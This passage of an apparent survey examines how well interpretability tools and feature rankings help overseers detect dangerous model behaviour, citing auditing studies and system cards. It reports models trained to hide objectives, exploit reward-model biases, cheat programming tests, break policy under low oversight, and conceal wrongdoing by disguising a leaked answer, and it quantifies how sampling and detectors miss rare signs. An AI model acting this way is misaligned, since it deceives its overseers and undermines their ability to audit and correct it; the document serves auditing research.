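The second proof relies on the fact that if one of these one-layer models is right on certain inputs with at most three different numbers, it is also right on more varied inputs built from the same numbers. The third uses the researchers' finding that the model pays more attention to larger numbers and copies the one it attends to most, so the proof can treat all the numbers well below the largest as one case. The proof has to assume the worst about everything this simplified account of the mechanism leaves out, which weakens the guarantee. Among proofs of the same type, those whose account fitted the model more closely gave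 tighter guarantees.

Someone who doesn't understand the model can prove a guarantee only by testing some of the inputs. The guarantee then grows in proportion to the number tested, and each longer proof contains the shorter ones. But this method is very inefficient, and 34 million operations would guarantee almost nothing. In the podcast interview *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, Gross says he first sets a proof's length and then decides how to divide up the inputs. Each of his compact proofs is therefore written for one length, and a reader who wants a stronger guarantee may have to start a different proof.

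Proof length is also a poor measure of human attention, because a computer does the checking. The overseer needs to read only the guarantee, provided they trust the checking program and the argument behind it. Proof length does not include the time it takes to find the proof. So far, researchers have used it mainly to grade explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs as a test of both accuracy and simplicity.

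Scaling the method up is difficult because small errors can combine in the worst possible way. When Gross and colleagues approximated three of a model's weight tables separately, the worst-case error in the product of the three was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee worthless. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows how to build a proof from a crosscoder, an SAE that describes several layers at once, but so far this gives no useful guarantee for a whole model.

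The same work did make single features more informative by training crosscoders on a small story-writing model with a penalty for several features acting on the same neuron. Keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron in one layer preserved 63% of the full reconstruction's performance, compared with 10% without the penalty. A stronger penalty made the full reconstruction worse.

### What people do with longer explanations

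Experiments with human readers suggest that new concepts take more attention than repeated terms. In *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) gave people sets of if–then rules and asked them to predict a system's answer, check a suggested answer, or decide whether a change to the input would alter it. They varied the length of the rules, the number of newly defined concepts and how often terms were repeated. New concepts affected performance more than repetition did, mainly by slowing people down. Every unfamiliar feature label is a new concept, which is a reason to count the labels an overseer has to learn as well as the features active on each token.

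A reader who can follow an explanation may still miss the model's mistakes. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) had 3,800 people, across a series of experiments, estimate the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. The model used either two or eight features of each apartment, and people saw either how it weighted them or only its prediction. Those who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at predicting its output.

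But people who saw the weights were worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes, such as its mistakes on apartments with unusual combinations of rooms. The researchers suggest that the extra information overloaded them. The models were simple and the participants were not trained auditors, so the effect may differ for overseers who read SAE features. If it holds for them too, a longer explanation could reduce the measured error while making the overseer more likely to miss a serious fault.

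## How much of a model's behaviour the top-ranked features account for

Researchers can test a ranked explanation without human readers. They keep the first k items, discard the rest and measure how much of the model's behaviour remains. Repeating this for several values of k gives a curve of faithfulness against the number of items kept. The height of the curve depends on how they ranked the items, what they held fixed and what they counted as success, so 80% in one experiment can be a weaker result than 60% in another.

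### Circuits of increasing size

Many of these curves describe circuits. A circuit is a set of a model's parts that together produce one behaviour, such as completing "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". To test a circuit, researchers disable everything outside it, for example by replacing each part's output with its average over other prompts. They then calculate

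faithfulness = (circuit's score − score with every part disabled) / (full model's score − score with every part disabled).

Suppose the score measures how strongly the model prefers "Mary" to "John". If the score is 3 for the full model, 2.4 for the circuit and 0 with every part disabled, the faithfulness is 80%. If another way of disabling parts gave −3 instead of 0, the faithfulness would be 90%, even though the circuit still scored 2.4. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) studied three published circuits and found that small, reasonable-looking changes in method often changed the result significantly.

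*MIB* (Mueller and colleagues, 2025), the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, scores each method by the area under its faithfulness curve across circuit sizes. A good score can hide a poor result at one size, as can a low average loss in a Matryoshka SAE.

The benchmark allows both nested and separate circuits. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), entrants in a competition that used it could submit either several circuits, which need not overlap, or one importance score for each part of the model, with the scores then producing nested circuits.

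Two kinds of method did best in *MIB*. Attribution methods estimate each part's effect, which gives a ranking. Mask optimisation searches directly for a set of parts to keep, and researchers can repeat the search for each size. A single ranking is therefore competitive with the alternatives, but this doesn't show how far it falls short of the best possible circuit at each size. Combining several methods and filtering out parts with unstable contributions helped in the competition, which suggests that a single ranking can put some parts near the top by chance.

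The size of a circuit also depends on the unit used to measure it. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Circuit Discovery* (2025) searched for circuits down to the level of single neurons and found that many neurons inside the components that coarser methods had marked as important were irrelevant. A circuit of ten components may look short but contain many neurons that an overseer doesn't need to read.

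### Attribution graphs

Attribution graphs are a practical example of reading a model's internals with limited attention. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), from Anthropic, introduced them to study simple behaviours of an 18-layer language model. Each graph explains how the model arrived at its next token on one prompt.

The method first replaces the model's multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), which transform the activation inside each layer and are the hardest parts to interpret, with a cross-layer transcoder. The transcoder imitates the MLPs using a small number of active features. It is similar to an SAE, but it predicts the MLPs' outputs instead of reconstructing its input, and one feature can contribute to several later layers.

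The imitation is imperfect, so the method adds an error node equal to the difference between the real output and the imitated one. Error nodes make the graph's arithmetic match the real model, but they have no label and no incoming connections, so a reader can't tell what they represent or where they came from.

Next, the method holds fixed the model's attention, which is how much each token draws on each earlier one. Features then affect one another in proportion to their strengths. The open-source tool *circuit-tracer*, which makes these graphs, computes the direct effect of every active feature, error node and input token on every other feature and on the scores of possible next tokens. Because attention is fixed, the graph does not show why the model attended to one token more than another.

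A node can matter without affecting the output directly, so its influence is the sum of its effects along every path to the output. Let M be the table of direct effects, ignoring their signs and scaled so that the effects entering each node add up to one. The total influence is then

M + M² + M³ + … = (I − M)⁻¹ − I,

where I is the identity matrix, M covers paths of one step, M² paths of two steps, and so on.

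In an invented example, an output gets 50% of its input from feature A, 30% from feature B and 20% from error node E. Feature A gets 65% of its own input from feature C and 35% from feature D. Feature B gets 50% from C and 50% from error node F. C's influence on the output is therefore 0.5 × 0.65 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.475, although C has no direct effect on it.

| Node | Influence | Running share of the total |
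|---|---|---|
| Feature A | 0.5 | 28% |
| Feature C | 0.475 | 54% |
| Feature B | 0.3 | 71% |
| Error node E | 0.2 | 82% |
| Feature D | 0.175 | 92% |
| Error node F | 0.15 | 100% |

Pruning keeps the most influential nodes until their combined share of the influence reaches a chosen threshold. An 80% threshold keeps four of these six nodes, and those four hold 82% of the influence. That figure overstates how much of the output a reader can trace, because influence counts the same effect again at each step along a path. Before pruning, a reader could trace 65% of the output back to C and D, and the other 35% came from error nodes. After pruning, they can trace only 47.5%.

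The number of nodes kept depends on the dictionary. Suppose one part of a model looks up facts about elephants, and the dictionary describes animals by 50 attributes, such as size and furriness. If each attribute supplies 2% of the input to that part, it takes 40 nodes to account for 80% of the input. With a dictionary that has an "elephant" feature, it would take one. But another part of the model may respond to size in general, and a dictionary of animals would split that input among every animal present. If a model uses both kinds of concept, neither dictionary gives short graphs everywhere.

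After pruning, people look at the texts that activate each remaining feature, merge features that seem to play the same role, and draw a simpler diagram of the groups. This takes time and judgement, and the result explains only one prompt. *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, a forum post, reports that its author spent several days annotating activations by hand before looking for a way to automate the work. Readers can check the finished diagram by steering with the features in it.

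### One ranking for many inputs

In *J-Miner*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how well a single ranking explains a model's decisions across many inputs. They trained versions of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model, to answer yes-or-no questions about texts, such as whether a message is spam. They translated each classifier's activations into words from its vocabulary and recorded which words were among the three strongest anywhere in a text.

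These words are names for internal signals. Only about 10% of activations matched a word in the text. In a complaint about the first *Twilight* film, for example, "amazing" was active on the word "soooo".

The researchers ranked the words by Δ, the difference between how often a word is active when the classifier outputs yes and how often it is active when the classifier outputs no. If a word is active in 70% of yes cases and 20% of no cases, Δ is 0.5. The best rule for predicting the output from that word alone has an accuracy of ½ + Δ/2, or 75%, when both outputs count equally. So the ranking puts the best single word first, at least on the data used to make it.

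The explanation consists of the top K words, so each list includes every word from the shorter lists. The researchers fitted new weights for each K, so the rule that combines the words changes with the length of the list. The table shows the percentage of new texts on which the explanation gives the same answer as the classifier. "Best pair" is the result of trying every pair of words on the original data.

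| Task | Top word | Top two | Best pair | Top 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 95.0 | 96.7 | 96.7 | 98.3 |
| Formality | 83.3 | 85.3 | 87.3 | 95.3 |
| Toxicity | 77.8 | 86.0 | 86.3 | 90.5 |
| Film reviews | 76.0 | 79.0 | 81.2 | 89.5 |
| Sentiment | 69.8 | 75.8 | 77.5 | 84.3 |
| Sarcasm | 58.3 | 63.7 | 63.7 | 75.0 |
| Average | 76.7 | 81.1 | 82.1 | 88.8 |

At two words, using one ranking reduces agreement by an average of one percentage point. This is good evidence for the first view at a length a person could easily read. The small loss is a little surprising, because the ranking scores each word separately and ignores overlap between them, so it is cruder than a greedy ranking. The loss at 16 words is unknown. Finding the smallest sufficient set is NP-hard, so the researchers compared the top 16 with random orders instead. The ranking beat the median random order by 20.6 points.

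Always giving the more common answer would match the classifiers about 54% of the time, which makes these percentages less impressive. On a scale where that baseline is 0% and perfect agreement is 100%, one word scores about 50% and 16 words about 76%. Features from an SAE worked about as well as words, averaging 91.7% agreement on four of the tasks, compared with 89.9% for words.

### Agreement for different reasons

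Agreement was much lower on the classifiers' mistakes. In Gao and colleagues' tests, a classifier got 281 texts wrong, and the 16-word rules gave the same wrong answer on 66.2% of them. On the texts classified correctly, the task results imply agreement of about 90%. Mistakes made up less than 9% of the texts, so they had little effect on the average, although an auditor would probably care about them most.

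The researchers also refitted the rules to the correct answers instead of the classifiers' answers, keeping the same words. These rules agreed with the classifiers 88.7% of the time and reproduced 63.7% of their mistakes, almost the same as before. Once the words are chosen, a rule fitted to the correct answers therefore explains the classifier nearly as well as one fitted to the classifier's answers.

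In another experiment, a separate model read each text and guessed which of the 16 words were active inside the classifier. With these guesses, the rules agreed with the classifiers 91.1% of the time, up from 88.8% with the real signals. Also training the separate model to match the classifiers' answers raised agreement to 93.3% but made its guesses about the signals less accurate. All 16 guesses were right on fewer than one text in five. Agreement with a model's behaviour can therefore rise while the account of its internals becomes less accurate.

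White (2026), in *Right Labels, Wrong Reasons*, found that different kinds of classifier can reach similar answers using different inputs. Six kinds of classifier, trained on the same data, disagreed on an average of 0.4% to 10.7% of predictions, depending on the dataset. Yet for one category of emails from the energy company Enron, the 20 most important words for one classifier included none of the top 20 for another. An explanation based only on behaviour might fit both classifiers well, but for each classifier, at most one of these lists could be a good guide to what it relied on.

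Interventions give better evidence. Gao and colleagues deleted the words that produced the most heavily weighted signal in the rule. The classifier's leaning towards yes or no moved in the predicted direction 12 percentage points more often than when they deleted random words. The rules therefore identify text that affects the classifier, although one deletion can change several internal signals.

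### Accurate on average, wrong for the case at hand

An explanation can also have a low average error but mislead its reader about the particular case it explains. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) distinguish two kinds of error. Fidelity error is an explanation's average error over cases similar to the one it explains. Relevance error is how much the model's answers vary among cases the explanation treats as equivalent. Suppose a bank tells an applicant that it approved their loan because of their income and low debts. If the bank's model would refuse 2% of applicants with the same income and debts, the relevance error is 2%.

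The experiments tested explanations with up to five weighted attributes on small neural networks trained on tabular data. LIME, a widely used explanation method, often had a lower fidelity error than the paper's own methods. But its relevance error was higher than that of the paper's exact method on 15 of 16 datasets and equal on the other. On credit application data, LIME and the exact method had almost identical fidelity errors (0.108 and 0.107), but their relevance errors were 0.043 and 0.007.

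The difference arises because LIME's explanations do not have to give the model's actual answer for the case they explain, and they missed it in all 160 tests. For explanations that do match the answer, Koriche and colleagues prove that

relevance error ≤ (1 + e^(−σ))ᵏ × fidelity error,

where k is the number of attributes and σ sets how close the similar cases are. The cases that share all k attributes make up at least 1/(1 + e^(−σ))ᵏ of the neighbourhood. If the whole error fell on those cases, it could be larger there than on average only by the factor in the formula.

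With σ = 1, the factor is 4.8 for five attributes and about 526 for 20. A low average error therefore guarantees less about the case at hand as the explanation gets longer. The factor describes only the worst case, however. When the researchers varied the length from one to eight attributes on four datasets, the relevance error of their own methods fell steadily. LIME's error did not always fall, and on one dataset its error at eight attributes was roughly four times that of the exact method.

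These networks were small, and the explanations describe their inputs. The same arithmetic would apply to a language model's features if they were binary and varied independently in the similar cases, but real features tend to occur together.

### Longer explanations that do worse

A larger budget may make an explanation worse if the explanation is learned from limited data. In rate-distortion theory, a larger budget never hurts, because the sender can leave the extra space blank. White tested decision trees, which imitate a classifier by checking a series of conditions on its inputs. The scores measure how well the trees reproduced the classifier's labels, on the same scale as the scores for activation oracles, where guessing gets 0.5.

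On a dataset about emotions in music, the score fell from 0.858 with about three features to 0.764 with about 20. On a dataset about yeast genes, it fell from 0.828 with about six features to 0.741 with about 50. White attributes both drops to overfitting. The longer trees had learned chance patterns in the training data, so they did worse on new cases.

White's method kept improving as it used more features, and White concludes that the choice of budget barely matters for this method. But the method was fitted and scored on the same cases, while the trees were scored on new ones. Overfitting doesn't show up in a test on the cases used for fitting, so the two curves are not comparable. Gao and colleagues avoided this problem by testing every list length on new texts.

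### How precise an explanation is

An explanation that scores highly on new data may still describe the model only roughly. Vaintrob (2025), in *Dmitry's Koan*, argues that people can interpret a neural network only at a given level of precision. Tables that predict the next word from the previous two or three are at the low-precision extreme. They account for almost all the improvement in prediction between an untrained network and a large Llama model, yet they predict text worse than GPT-1, an early and very weak language model. At the high-precision extreme, an explanation would have to cover all the noise and every passage the model had memorised.

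Such tables can score so well because of the baseline they are compared with. Suppose a language model has a loss of 2, where lower means better predictions. The loss rises to 3 when an SAE's reconstruction replaces the activation, and to 13 when researchers erase the activation. The SAE has then recovered 10 of the 11 points of loss that erasing the activation added, or 91%. Erasing the activation harms the model's predictions so much that almost any reconstruction would score well by comparison.

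Expressing the drop in prediction quality as an equivalent reduction in training compute is a stricter test. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from a 16-million-feature SAE, the model's predictions dropped to about the level of a model trained with a tenth of the compute.

An explanation with the same score may omit more of the mechanism in a larger model. One interpretability researcher has suggested that destroying 95% of GPT-2's circuits might change its predictions considerably, while GPT-4 might still make many of its most common predictions with only 5% of its circuits.

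An explanation of a larger model could score better while leaving out far more circuits. Suppose we rank a model's circuits by how much they contribute to the score, and the nth contributes in proportion to 1/n. If the model has 1,000 circuits, the top 5% account for 60% of the score, and an explanation limited to them leaves out 950 circuits. If it has a million, the top 5% account for 79%, but the explanation leaves out 950,000. Nobody knows whether real circuits follow this pattern, or even how to count them.

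*Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* (Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues, 2026) gives some direct evidence that a small part of a language model can reproduce the probabilities of the likeliest next tokens. The paper estimated which part of each given size best reproduces the model's full output. The result held in a variety of models, and the small part came mostly from the early layers. If explanations are scored on getting those tokens right, an explanation of that small part could score highly while covering little of the rest of the model.

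Vaintrob proposes choosing a level of precision and studying a version of the model degraded to that level. Researchers would add noise to the model's weights, keeping them close to the originals, until its loss reached the chosen level. In theory, the noise mainly removes circuits that take a lot of information to describe and improve predictions only slightly, such as memorised quotations. Researchers could then test whether their explanation accounts for everything the degraded model does. They could also describe the explanation's precision in familiar terms, for example by saying that an explanation of a new model predicts text as well as an older model does.

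This would in effect rank circuits by usefulness per bit. Ideally, each noisier copy would contain a subset of the circuits in the one before, so explanations of the copies could be nested. But a reader of the essay pointed out that two copies with the same loss may have lost different fragile circuits. Another suggested that circuits might weaken gradually instead of disappearing at a particular level of noise. Vaintrob thinks this is likely in most cases, which would leave no clear point at which only the general circuits remain.

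## Whether signs of danger rank high enough to be read

Researchers measure how often auditors miss a sign of danger by planting a fault in a model and asking them to find it without telling them what it is.

### The hidden-objective audit

In March 2025, Anthropic researchers led by Samuel Marks published an audit of this kind. They trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and challenged four teams to identify it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three teams succeeded.

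Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe the two stages of training that produced the objective. The model, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, was first trained on invented documents about a supposed Oxford study of reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. The study listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal this. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the audit, the auditor had to discover that the model knew its odd habits exploited errors in the scoring, and finding a few of the habits was not enough.

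Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave the same task to AI agents instead of people in *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*. A single agent succeeded 13% of the time, and pooling many agents' findings raised this to 42%, according to a summary of the work. Bricken and colleagues say that interpretability tools and semantic search, which finds training documents by meaning, were key to success.

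With the interpretability tool, agents could succeed when the SAE was trained on the same data as the model, but they failed when the SAE's training data lacked the invented documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later trained an SAE on general text only, and it did not reliably improve the agents' results. It had features for single biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea of exploiting a reward model. Like deception in the three-feature dictionary described earlier, the decisive sign was missing from the list, not just ranked low.

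What the NLAs mentioned also depended on the layer. An NLA trained on a layer just before the model's midpoint mentioned reward-model bias, sometimes naming the Oxford study. NLAs trained on layers two-thirds of the way through the model mentioned specific biases but not their common cause. An overseer who reads only one layer has therefore excluded a lot of information before ranking anything.

Auditors could also succeed without looking inside the model. Agents that could search only the first-stage documents often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford study almost immediately. Agents that could search all the training data did worse, because they expected the fault to come from later stages and mostly searched those. In an online discussion, Marks acknowledged that semantic search was a good baseline for the task, which makes the SAE's contribution less impressive.

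### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models because one is a small sample. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery and a secret preference for Russia's interests, in versions of Llama 3.3 70B. They trained some models on examples of the behaviour and others on documents describing it, then used two methods to train the models not to confess.

An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. The table shows some average success rates.

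| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Many varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Many chats in which the model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Many chats in which the agent's tool writes the start of the reply | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools read only outputs. Tools based on internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on models with the stronger training against confession. SAE features gave little benefit on any type of model.

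The SAE tool ran the model on 50 general prompts and kept the 50 strongest features on each token. If the prompts averaged 20 tokens, this would produce 50,000 feature activations. The tool therefore discarded features about syntax, then tokens whose remaining features had no common theme.

In one case, SAE features clearly helped the agent detect a model's scepticism of AI regulation. The agent succeeded in 8 of 16 runs with the features, compared with 1 of 16 with chat alone. Features for AI governance and criticism of government systems led it to ask about AI policy. It succeeded in 14 of 16 runs with activation oracles and in 15 of 16 with each of two output-based tools.

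In another case, the model cheated on programming problems by writing code that only passed the tests. The agent saw a useful active feature, one for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but it kept asking general questions about puzzles and code and missed the fault.

Sheshadri and colleagues report how often the agent succeeded, but not where the decisive features ranked. Without the ranks, readers can't tell whether the agent failed because the feature was missing from the dictionary, because it ranked too low for the agent to see, or because the agent read it and drew the wrong conclusion. Each problem needs a different remedy. Because the planted behaviour is known, researchers could label the relevant features in advance and record the rank of the highest one. That would show how many failures a longer list could prevent.

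The scores also don't measure false alarms, since every model has a hidden behaviour and nine of the ten guesses can be wrong without penalty. By contrast, Anthropic's 2026 audit tested three models trained to be saboteurs and two harmless ones, so an auditor who suspected all five would be wrong about two.

### Simple rules, known exactly

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) planted simpler faults but knew exactly what an auditor should find. They trained 720 versions of Gemma-2-2B to make yes-or-no decisions from ten facts. For example, a model might break a safety policy only when oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70. An AI agent saw ten decisions and had to predict the rest.

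A third of the models explained their decisions truthfully, a third gave false explanations, and the rest had not been trained to explain themselves. When the explanations were true, asking the model worked at least as well as any tool. When they were false or missing, estimating how much each of the ten facts influenced the decision improved accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. SAE features and circuit tracing did not reliably improve accuracy.

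The SAE agents received the features with the most influence on the decision, so a poor choice of ranking rule can't easily explain their failure. Zhong and colleagues found that influence scores on the facts separated those that mattered to the decision from those that did not, while scores from most other methods mainly reflected which facts were present and their values. With those methods, an overseer would learn that the model had read the word "logging", but not that the word had affected its decision. The successful tool also had an easier task, because it ranked ten known facts instead of thousands of learned features.

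Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on what any tool can add. Let Y be the model's decision on a new case X, D the decisions already seen, V the model's own explanation and W the tool's output. The tool can raise the best achievable accuracy by at most

√(½ I(Y; W | D, V, X)),

with information measured in nats. This is conditional mutual information again, the quantity that must be zero in Equitz and Cover's theorem. Here, a value of zero means that the tool reveals nothing the auditor couldn't already have predicted. A feature can therefore be accurate, important to the model and useless to this particular reader.

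Planting a fault can damage a model in other ways. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, retrained 80 of the Pando models with a gentler method. The models that regained most of their general ability tended to become easier to audit with the logit lens, which translates activations into likely next words. In a separate set of 19 test models, the logit lens also worked better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). Damage to the test models may therefore explain some failures of interpretability tools on planted faults.

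### What system cards report

System cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, cover faults that nobody planted. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) lists SAE features, attribution graphs and activation oracles among its practical tools for investigating behaviour. Its card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026) describes two cases in which earlier versions of the model covered up wrongdoing.

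In one case, the model ran an overly broad database search that returned records it was not supposed to see, which contained the answer to its task. No worrying features were active when it wrote the search, which suggests it found the records by accident. Once the answer appeared, features for cheating and for having privileged information became strongly active. The model then submitted the exact figure with a deliberately widened margin of error, while features for avoiding suspicion and strategic manipulation were active.

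This is good evidence that an SAE can contain features for the kind of danger an overseer worries about, but weaker evidence that a ranking would have revealed the danger, because the researchers were examining transcripts they already knew were suspicious. Much of the deception was also visible in the text, where the model reasoned that its margin should look "tight but not implausibly tight". Anthropic's account of the case lists the active features but does not give their ranks.

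Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5 (2026) reports internal signs that the model represents its reckless actions as wrong. Anthropic's CHIVE project (2026) finds unexpected behaviour in real use and explains it by editing prompts. But its agents with tools for reading activations predicted the effects of the edits no better than agents that read only the transcript.

### Harmful intent and simple probes

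A danger can also go unnoticed because no single feature represents it. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SAE features could detect harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B. They compared the features with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the model's activations. Both used 4,046 training prompts. The harder test used 3,850 prompts from other sources, including jailbreaks that were not in the training set.

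The linear probe almost always rated harmful prompts above harmless ones, scoring 0.999 on the harder test, where guessing would score 0.5. The best single SAE feature could not properly separate even the training examples. About 20 features together could, and they also worked on new prompts of the same kind, but they did clearly worse on the harder test. Training the SAE further on chat data closed about half the gap.

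One explanation is that the dictionary spreads the information over many features, and another is that it loses some of it. To find out, Smith and colleagues trained a probe on the SAE's full reconstruction of each activation. If the information were only spread out, this probe would do as well as the original probe. It scored only 0.002 lower on familiar kinds of prompt but 0.048 lower on the harder test, so the dictionary had also lost information that mattered for unfamiliar attacks.

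A short list of features can miss a sign of danger simply because the sign is spread across many features. Suppose 20 independent features each separate harmful from harmless prompts by half a standard deviation, with normally distributed noise. Any one feature has an AUC of 0.64, five combined have 0.79, and all 20 have 0.94. An overseer who inspected the features one at a time would see 20 weak hints and no clear warning.

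Other tests agree in part. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) looked at whether a model can tell that a question is answerable. On familiar data, accuracy was about 0.8 for the best SAE features and 0.9 for linear probes. On unfamiliar data, a few features matched the probe, but an auditor would not know in advance which ones. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) found that SAEs sometimes beat simpler methods on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of those methods brought no consistent improvement. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) found that SAEs recovered only 9% of the known features in artificial data.

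Marks disputes what the harmful-intent test shows about SAEs. He argues that even a perfect dictionary might not produce classifiers that work better on unfamiliar data, because there is no strong reason why relying on a few concepts should help. He sees more promise for SAEs where nobody can collect examples that isolate the problem. For example, it may be hard to find data that separates a model that gives its own answer from one that gives the answer people expect. Neel Nanda, one of the DeepMind researchers, replied that SAEs should be useful for tasks people care about, and that such a large gap suggests the SAEs failed to find the right concepts.

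Where labelled examples exist, a probe is the better choice, but nobody can train one for a danger that has not yet appeared.

### Four ways to rank the same features

Auditors who use a list have ranked features by strength, influence on the output, change since an earlier version of the model, and relevance to a stated concern. In an invented example, four features are active while a model edits a configuration file and hides the change. Each feature has a relevance score out of 10 for the question "Is the model hiding something?"

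| Feature | Strength | Influence | Rise since earlier version | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration files | 9 | 0.9 | 0.15 | 1 |
| Finishing the task | 4 | 2.4 | 0.2 | 2 |
| Cheerful tone | 3 | 0.3 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Concealment | 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 9 |

Each rule puts a different feature first. "Concealment" comes last by strength and by rise, third by influence, and first by relevance.

Ranking signals by strength mostly puts the text's subject at the top. This can reveal that a model keeps returning to one topic, but it ranks a weak signal low even when that signal changes the model's decision. Sheshadri and colleagues ranked this way and needed two filters to make the result readable.

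Ranking by influence puts whatever drives the next output at the top. Dupre la Tour and Mossing found more features that could steer a misbehaving model this way, and pruning attribution graphs follows the same principle. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a set of notes on the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic also used this ranking to pick out important features. But it gives a low rank to beliefs that the model isn't acting on at that moment, such as a suspicion that it is being tested.

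A feature's influence on behaviour can also change direction as its strength changes. When Anthropic's researchers weakened Mythos Preview's feature for "unsafe and risky code", the model stopped searching for credentials it should not use and worked by ordinary means. Moderately strengthening the feature also reduced the searching, because the model refused the task more often. In some other settings, moderate strengthening increased misbehaviour before refusals took over. A score based on a small change at one strength could miss this reversal.

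Ranking by difference puts what recent training changed near the top. The OpenAI researchers who studied emergent misalignment used this method, and Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* has a section on comparing internal representations during training. The method suits planted faults particularly well, because planting them is a recent change. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that planting faults through narrow training may make their models easier to audit than models whose faults arise more gradually.

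A list sorted by increase ranks faults that were already there too low. In Mythos Preview, the later stages of training increased cheating and overeagerness most, while concealment and destructive actions became slightly less common. Signs of concealment and destructive actions would therefore tend to appear near the bottom, even if those behaviours still occurred. Anthropic also found no clear correlation between how much a feature's activation had shifted and how much steering with it changed behaviour, so the features that changed most may not be the ones that matter most.

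Ranking by relevance puts what the overseer asked about at the top and pushes everything else far down the list. The ranking also depends on how the overseer measures relevance. Smith and colleagues ranked features by how much their activity differed between harmful and harmless prompts. One of the highest-ranked was a feature for question marks, because only the harmless prompts included questions. The researchers noticed this flaw in the data because they could read what the feature stood for, and they corrected it.

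An overseer who doesn't know which rule will work can take one feature from each list in turn. A feature in place r on any of the four lists then appears by place 4r, so "concealment" would be among the first four. The overseer may have to read up to four times as much as with the best rule. Any ranking may also stop being informative if the model under training has information about how the ranking works.

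### How much to read to meet a rare behaviour

A feature can rank high only if the overseer's sample includes a case where it is active. If a behaviour occurs in a fraction p of cases, the chance of meeting it at least once in n independent cases is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one example of a sign that appears in a fraction p of explanations, an overseer reading at random has to read about 3/p of them. Anthropic reports that in seven of about 2,700 turns of ordinary coding work by Mythos Preview, explanations of the model's activations suggested that it thought it was being tested, though it never said so in the text.

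| Frequency | Cases for a 50% chance | Cases for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 7 in 2,700 | 270 | 1,150 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6,900 | 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 69,000 | 300,000 |

Real cases often cluster, which makes them harder to find. The 2,700 turns came from 465 transcripts. If the seven turns were in seven separate transcripts, an overseer would need to read about 200 transcripts for a 95% chance of finding one. If all seven were in the same transcript, the overseer would need to read about 1,400.

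The 50 prompts in the AuditBench tool look few compared with these numbers. A feature active on 1% of prompts has a 39% chance of appearing in them at all, and one active on 0.1% has a 5% chance. Some behaviours also need a specific trigger. One model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else, and none of the tools based on internals helped the agent find this. When a tool had the model write the user's messages, the model produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 runs. Choosing better prompts can therefore help more than ranking features on poor ones.

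Sampling within a long response has the same weakness. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for test awareness by explaining 50 random tokens from each transcript. On a test involving blackmail, this method found less awareness than the model expressed openly. The responses were thousands of tokens long, and the model mentioned the test in only a small part of the text. If that part were 20 tokens out of 3,000, a sample of 50 would miss it about 70% of the time.

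An automatic detector can check every conversation and rank them so that the overseer reads only the most suspicious, but it has to be extremely accurate. Suppose three conversations in 300,000 are harmful, and a detector scores 0.999, like the linear probe on unfamiliar prompts. On average, about 300 harmless conversations will still rank above a harmful one. With a score of 0.951, like the probe on the SAE's reconstruction, about 15,000 will. At one minute per conversation, reading those harmless conversations would take 5 hours with the first detector and 250 hours with the second.
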